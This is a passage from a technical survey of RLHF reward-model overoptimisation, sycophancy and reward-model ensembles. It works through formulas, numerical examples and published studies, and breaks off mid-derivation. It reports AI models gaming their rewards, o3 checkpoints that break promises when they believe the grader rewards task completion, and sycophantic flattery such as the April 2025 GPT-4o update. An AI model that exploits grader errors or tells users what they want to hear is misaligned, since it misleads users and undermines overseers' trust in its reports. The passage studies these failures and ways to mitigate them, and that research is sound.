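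Larger proxy reward models did less damage, and so did those trained on more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

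The experiment measured only how badly a proxy copied the gold model. If human raters had overrated confident answers, a gold model trained on their choices could have done the same, and the gold score would have counted those answers as improvements. The reward models also all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors. The researchers warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

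The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning results also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

#### How much data a search can use

More recent work asks how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. They assume that qualities are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and that a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain is then at most

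$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term limits how far the policy can move towards good responses, even with a perfect reward model. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and, in this model, contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the expected quality of that response grows only with the square root of a logarithm. The researchers therefore recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by about 6.2.

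To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score each proxy could reach by best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that returns to more data diminish quickly, but supports the exact formula less strongly.

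A model supplied the labels, as in the 2022 experiment. The researchers also reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training a new policy. They propose testing with human preferences and policy training next.

### High rewards at almost no divergence

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

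The policy achieves this by occasionally writing responses with enormous rewards. Suppose that the reference policy gets a reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses. A new policy writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise matches the reference policy. Its average reward is higher by at least about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead gets rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses, the average still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence falls to 0.002.

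With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the first change would require a divergence of about 9.9, because rewards above 1,000 would be almost impossible under the reference policy. Choosing more extreme rewards wouldn't reduce the divergence.

If the enormous rewards are errors, the new policy is hardly more useful than the reference policy, since at least 99% of its responses are the same as before. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and might still improve quality.

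The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked roughly like a bell curve. They then searched directly for text with an extreme score, but the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Writing this text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35. These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for overoptimisation in these models, although no search can cover all possible texts.

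Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because the errors depended on quality. Quality falls for the same reason in the length example, since the reward there has ordinary tails.

### Low test error and a bad policy

A common defence of a reward model is that it does well on held-out data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this guarantees by comparing the model's average error on the data with the policy's regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy.

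A sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which optimising a model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. Regularisation of the kind used in RLHF doesn't remove the problem.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is useless, but the reward model scores it 5 points above the others, which are equally good and correctly scored. The average error is only 0.0005 points, and a test on 5,000 random comparisons would include the useless response about once. With τ = 1, the trained policy writes it 1.5% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it does so 69% of the time, because halving τ squares the factor by which the error multiplies the response's odds.

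A stronger penalty would prevent this failure, but a rarer and more overrated response could cause the same failure under it, even if the average error were just as low. Developers who want a guarantee therefore need to know how large the errors are on responses that barely appear in the data.

### Limiting the optimisation

#### KL penalties and early stopping

KL penalties and early stopping both limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found the two equivalent in their experiment. Adding a penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and only made training settle earlier. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

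Either method can work if developers know where to stop. In the length example, stopping at λ = 2 keeps the whole improvement of 1.00. Developers can't find that point from the reward, so they need an independent measure of quality, such as new human ratings of the policy's current responses. Those ratings can expose errors that the reward model made in fitting the data, but not mistakes that the new raters also make.

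Developers can also collect new comparisons and refit the reward model before optimising against the old one does much damage. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. Even under these assumptions, new rounds reduce only the damage represented by $b$ and don't recover the effort wasted on random errors, as in the best-of-100 example.

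#### Limits on the reward

Another remedy is to cap the reward at a maximum score. This rules out the heavy-tailed failure and would also make the useless response less frequent. If the cap left that response only 1 point above the others, the policy would write it 0.07% of the time at τ = 0.5, instead of 69%.

A cap can do better than the best KL penalty. In the length example, if developers stop rewarding length beyond $x=2$, weakening the penalty only moves the policy towards the reference policy's own replies above that length, most of which are barely longer than 2. The gain in average quality peaks at about 1.20 and settles at 1.19 as the penalty vanishes. If the developers set the cap at $x=4$ instead, average quality falls back to where it started once the penalty is weak enough. Choosing a good cap takes the same outside knowledge as choosing when to stop optimising.

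Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can itself make the reward wrong. An agent that trades shares may face rare but enormous gains and losses, and a capped reward gives it no more reason to avoid an enormous loss than an ordinary one.

Correcting one known bias is less drastic, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length correction to the training objective didn't reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. Apparently, the policy had ways other than length to raise its score without improving.

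#### Penalties on rare situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes replacing the KL penalty. It calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's level. By this definition, the length example counts as reward hacking beyond λ = 4, despite the initial correlation of 0.94.

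Their first change is to measure distance by chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1.$$

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours responses that the reference policy hardly ever writes. In the length example, going from λ = 1 to λ = 4 raises the KL divergence from 0.5 to 8 and the chi-squared divergence from 1.7 to about 8.9 million. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that wrote one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

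A short argument shows why this helps. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations, with correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. The true reward equals $\rho$ times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with it, and that part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Moving the policy can shift the average of anything by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It follows that

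$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\rho\times\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

At λ = 1, this guarantees an improvement in quality of at least 0.54 in the length example, where the actual improvement is 0.75. At λ = 2, where quality is highest, it guarantees no improvement. The penalty makes optimisation safer but gives up some real improvements. The guarantee requires an estimate of $\rho$, which developers can get only by measuring true quality on a sample of the reference policy's responses. As the correlation gets stronger, they can safely use a weaker penalty.

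The second change concerns agents that act over many steps. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy gets into each situation and what it does there. Suppose an agent opens a restricted database at its first step and then acts as the reference policy would inside it. The usual penalty counts only the first step, but the occupancy measures also differ for the rest of the task because the reference policy almost never enters the database.

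The researchers tested both changes in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Penalising occupancy led to higher true reward than penalising actions in all of these settings. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength. The method trains an extra network to estimate how far the occupancy measures differ, so the safeguard depends on another learned approximation.

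All of these limits rely on the reference policy being a safe starting point. If that policy already flatters users, staying close to it preserves the flattery.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Optimisation may also affect what a model pursues. In July 2026, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a test of whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke an explicit promise 87%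 of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend varied in strength between tests, and the training aimed at capabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models fitted to human preferences.

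## Sycophancy: one human bias followed from label to behaviour

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. An assistant is sycophantic if it accepts a false claim because the user believes it, or praises a weak business plan because the user wrote it. Agreeing with a user who is right, for example that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, isn't sycophancy. An assistant can also contradict a user's claim while validating their behaviour, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy.

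### A mild preference for agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the bias in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

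The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They scored replies with the reward model that Anthropic had fitted to a mix of human and AI judgments and used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the bias, because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

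*From Preference Data to Personalization* adds a check that the 2023 analysis lacked, which is whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model graded how far each response validated the user. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
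|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for having correct claims confirmed. The Arena figure for invalid claims is a clear exception. Even when agreement is warranted, a reward model might learn from it the simpler rule that agreement earns reward, and apply that rule to false claims. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

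### When training amplifies the bias

By the covariance rule, a trait spreads during training if it goes with higher reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to prompts in which the user states a false belief. They divide the reference policy's replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. With λ = 1/τ as before, training makes endorsement more common exactly when

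$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{endorse}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]>\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big],$$

where each average is over the reference policy's replies of that kind.

When λ is small, the condition is that endorsing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference equals the average log-odds of raters choosing an endorsing reply over a correcting one. We can therefore predict the effect of light optimisation from the bias in the comparisons.

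Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect of training on sycophancy, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring replies. Suppose that half of the reference policy's replies endorse the false belief and half correct it. The corrections all score 1, while 95% of the endorsements are clumsy and score 0, and 5% are very persuasive and score 3. Raters would choose the correction about 70% of the time. Training at λ = 1 reduces endorsement from 50% to 42%, but training at λ = 2 raises it to 74%, and at λ = 3 to 95%, because the policy has learned to write persuasive endorsements. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

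Shapira and colleagues add that amplification effectively disappears when the reference policy is confident enough to endorse almost no false beliefs. However, it can still be large when λ is high. If 1% of replies endorse a false belief and the reward model scores them 0.5 points above the rest, their share rises to only 1.6% at λ = 1 but to 60% at λ = 10.

To measure how often reward models favour endorsement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters gave the supportive replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model,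 sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and decreased on the others.

The gap in reward thus predicted the direction of the change, but the cause of the gap is less certain. The instructions may have altered the tone and length of the replies as well as their content, and these changes in style may have affected the rewards. The test set is also imperfect, since one of three randomly chosen prompts in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief.

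Earlier results from Claude 2 were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that using its reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and adjusted its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. The condition predicts mixed results if the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

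### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that changes the trained policy as little as possible. Among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. They prove that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward of every endorsing reply to such a prompt:

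$$c=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{endorse}}[e^{\lambda r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}[e^{\lambda r}]}\right\}.$$

In the example above, a penalty of about 1 point at λ = 3 brings endorsement back from 95% to 50%. But the penalty lowers the score of all endorsing replies equally, so it doesn't affect the shift from clumsy endorsements to persuasive ones, which rise from 5% of endorsements before training to 99.8% afterwards. Users would hear their false beliefs confirmed as often as before training, but far more convincingly.

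The penalty also requires detecting which prompts contain a false belief and which replies endorse it. Endorsement can be implicit, as when a reply mentions only the facts that suit the user. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may also learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers left testing to later work, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

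### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

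OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement about the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including some to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

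OpenAI could state these facts from its own records, but it inferred how they led to sycophancy. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

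The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 points below an honest one, while the ratings score it 0.6 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.1 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

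The A/B tests were a weak check for sycophancy. They measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a sycophantic model could score well by winning the same approval that the new reward signal had trained it to win. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy evaluations in its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Approval and benefit

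Cheng and colleagues measured how affirmation affects the people who receive it. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on one dataset was zero by design. That dataset contained 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the community answered yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harms.

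The rates for the harmful statements and for a third dataset, of general advice questions, count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so these rates don't describe everything a user would see.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation on seven-point scales:

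| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but still clear. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on willingness to make amends ran from −0.75 to −0.22. Neither a warmer or more neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed their judgments of the conflict. The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the result.

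The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the harm done by affirmation from the good done by disapproval. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The main measures were intentions that participants reported immediately afterwards. In the live chats, the model received only the participant's side of the conflict, and some participants may have deserved its support.

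Even with these limits, the results in the last columns of the table are a problem for anyone who trains models on approval. People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to repair a relationship, and they were more inclined to seek such replies again. A thumbs-up records the first reaction but not what happened to the relationship.

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because when users share a bias, a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely. Recruiting a different mix of users might not help much either, since Cheng and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed how strongly people favoured the affirming replies.

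The Reddit community, which had no stake in the conflict, had condemned the behaviour that participants in the first two experiments came to defend. Shapira and colleagues suggest a related reason to have different people write prompts and rate replies. They conjecture that ratings by the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic models than independent ratings do, because that person may hold the misconception the prompt contains. The high figure for invalid moral claims on Arena, where users vote on replies in their own conversations, fits this idea. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect.

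### Sycophancy without human raters

Human preferences are only one source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some of it comes from the text the model first learned from or from the example answers used in fine-tuning.

AI feedback can also introduce sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The paper then trained copies of a small Llama model on the resulting grades. Copies trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for a neutral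 version. The effect is small, and the paper chose 20 values likely to produce it. When values were picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

The same paper tested 14 released models on 3,298 messages from invented users. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so the high rates aren't an unavoidable result of current training. The average rate was 34% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

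The newest models in the test included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and their successors may behave differently. A low rate also doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because the messages contain false, disputed or unverifiable claims but no plainly valid ones. A model that challenged everything would get a perfect score.

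## Averaging several reward models

Averaging several reward models can reduce errors caused by random factors in training, such as the order of the comparisons. The benefit depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

### Ways to combine the models

Suppose that $J$ reward models score the same response and that model $j$ gives it $r_j$. The simplest combination is the mean, $\bar r$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules, the lowest score and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

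$$r_{\text{low}}=\min_j r_j,\qquad r_{\text{pen}}=\bar r-\frac{\gamma}{J}\sum_{j}(r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

The penalty is the variance of the models' scores, multiplied by a strength γ that developers choose. The table shows how the rules treat three replies, of which only the first is any good:

| Reply | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
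| Overrated by one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Overrated by every model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean works best when the models' errors are moderate and some are too high while others are too low. A single large error can still decide the result, as it does in the second row. Taking the lowest score works if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The penalty works if the models disagree about the responses that some of them overrate. All three rules rank the last reply above the sound one.

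Taking the lowest score also requires the models to share a scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set. One model might score every reply to a prompt 10 points higher than another model does. This difference doesn't change which reply has the highest mean, but the higher-scoring model would never supply the lowest score, so it would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

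Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2024, called WARM (weight averaged reward models). It averages the networks' internal weights instead of their scores. If $\theta_j$ is the list of weights in model $j$, the merged model has weights

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\theta_j.$$

Developers then run one merged model during policy training instead of $J$ models. A network's score isn't a linear function of its weights, so the merged model's score generally differs from the mean of the original models' scores, but the two are close when the models' weights are close. In practice, developers keep the weights close by starting all the models from the same pretrained network. Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a single reward model in *UMM-RM*. They add that merging may reduce variance if the parts make sufficiently different errors and their weights can be averaged without damage, though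 it may also increase bias.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus an error $e_j$. The errors average zero and have the same variance σ² (σ is a standard deviation here, not the logistic function). Let ρ be the average correlation between two models' errors. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances and divides by $J^2$:

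$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{(J-1)\rho}{J}\right).$$

As $J$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². Independent models would give a variance of σ²/$J$, so we can express the result as an effective number of models:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more models can never raise this above 2. With ρ = 0.2, five models are equivalent to 2.78 independent ones, so making five models less alike can help more than adding 95 similar ones.

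These formulas are classical. Survey statisticians use the same correction, which Kish described in 1965, when people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Afrin and Shihab's contribution is to connect the formulas to what happens when a system searches for high scores, and they don't claim the formulas themselves as new.

In the earlier best-of-100 example, the selected response had an average quality of 1.77 with one reward model and would have had 2.51 with a perfect one. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models raises this to 1.98, and averaging a hundred raises it to 2.04. Averaging five independent models would raise it to 2.29.

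Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much the search overstates the winner's quality, $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ for $n$ candidates, also applies to an ensemble. For Gaussian errors, $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's mean error. With σ = 1 and 100 candidates, the limit is 3.03 for one model and 2.16 for a hundred models whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5. Searching about 9,100 candidates with that ensemble raises the limit back to 3.03.

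The proof uses a standard argument about the largest of many random errors. Its new contribution is to apply that argument to the response an ensemble selects and to make the correlation between models explicit. The limit still assumes that large errors are rare, which a low correlation doesn't guarantee.

### What ensembles prevent

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters. They fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

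In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three ways of combining scores beat the average single model. They raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, taking the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, while taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and that weight lowered the gold score considerably. Adding a fourth reward model noticeably improved the results, but a fifth usually helped little.

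This is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors from fitting, but it reveals little about biases that raters share, because the reversed labels favoured no particular kind of response. Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, this one couldn't detect biases in the gold model.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and looked for what made the reward models differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task and repeated this at three model sizes, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

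The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they differed when the researchers used one model to select the best of several responses. Models from the same pretraining run as that model also overrated the selected response, whereas models from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. In two of the three tasks, models from different runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

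A likely reason is that the comparisons don't determine how to score unusual text, so each model relies on features it learned in pretraining. Models that share those features tend to make the same mistakes on new responses, even if they were fine-tuned on the data in a different order. Consistent with this, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single models. Using the lowest score in the ensemble did worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, contrary to what Coste and colleagues' results might suggest.

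Even the more varied ensembles allowed some reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. The models shared an architecture, task labels and pretraining text from the same source, so using different seeds couldn't remove errors caused by any of these.

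#### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining several models takes much more compute than fine-tuning one model several times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces compute further by giving one reward model three output layers that share all the layers below them. Reinforcement learning with this model reached gold scores similar to those reached with three separate models. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning three copies of the same network adds little useful variety beyond the last layer.

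Weight averaging requires models with compatible weights, so developers can't use it to combine the differently pretrained models that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

Fu and Xue compared their method with WARM and with ensembles of four models, all built on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their method generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or any of the ensemble rules. But this evidence is weak. They trained the gold model on the same human preference data as the other models, so it could share biases they learned from it. The single reward model also agreed with only 44.6% of people's choices on a helpfulness test, worse than guessing, and averaging the ensemble's scores raised this to only 55.0%.

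### Errors across model families

Mixing models from different companies seems like an obvious way to get more variety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by comparing their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used existing results from two leaderboards, HELM with 71 language models and a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349, each covering more than 12,000 questions.

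When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after controlling for shared companies and, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, shared architectures. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

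Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, and if the answer key itself is wrong, good models will appear to share a mistake. The models were also answering questions, not scoring responses. But when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes.

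Kohli's 2026 study of model judges, which Afrin and Shihab cite, found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

#### A panel that rewarded wrong answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a mixed panel of graders by training a small Qwen3 model against it on grade-school mathematics problems. Neither the model nor the graders were given the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability a grader gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

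When the model graded itself, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four graders: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still fell after an initial improvement, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the graders rewarded even when the answer was wrong.

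Averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious. If three graders give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. One very low probability can therefore prevent a high reward, but in this experiment the policy found wrong solutions that few graders scored low. The graders were small language models answering a question, and the researchers didn't test using the lowest score as the reward or penalizing disagreement. The result shows that graders from different model families can share exploitable errors, though not every panel will necessarily fail this way.

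### Agreement doesn't show that models are right

Developers may hope to catch such failures by watching for disagreement. To see what disagreement measures, suppose that each error has two independent parts, $e_j=c+u_j$. All the models share the part $c$, while $u_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. Let $D$ be the variance of the models' scores for a response, as in the penalty. Both true quality and $c$ appear in every score, so they cancel when we subtract the mean score. On average,

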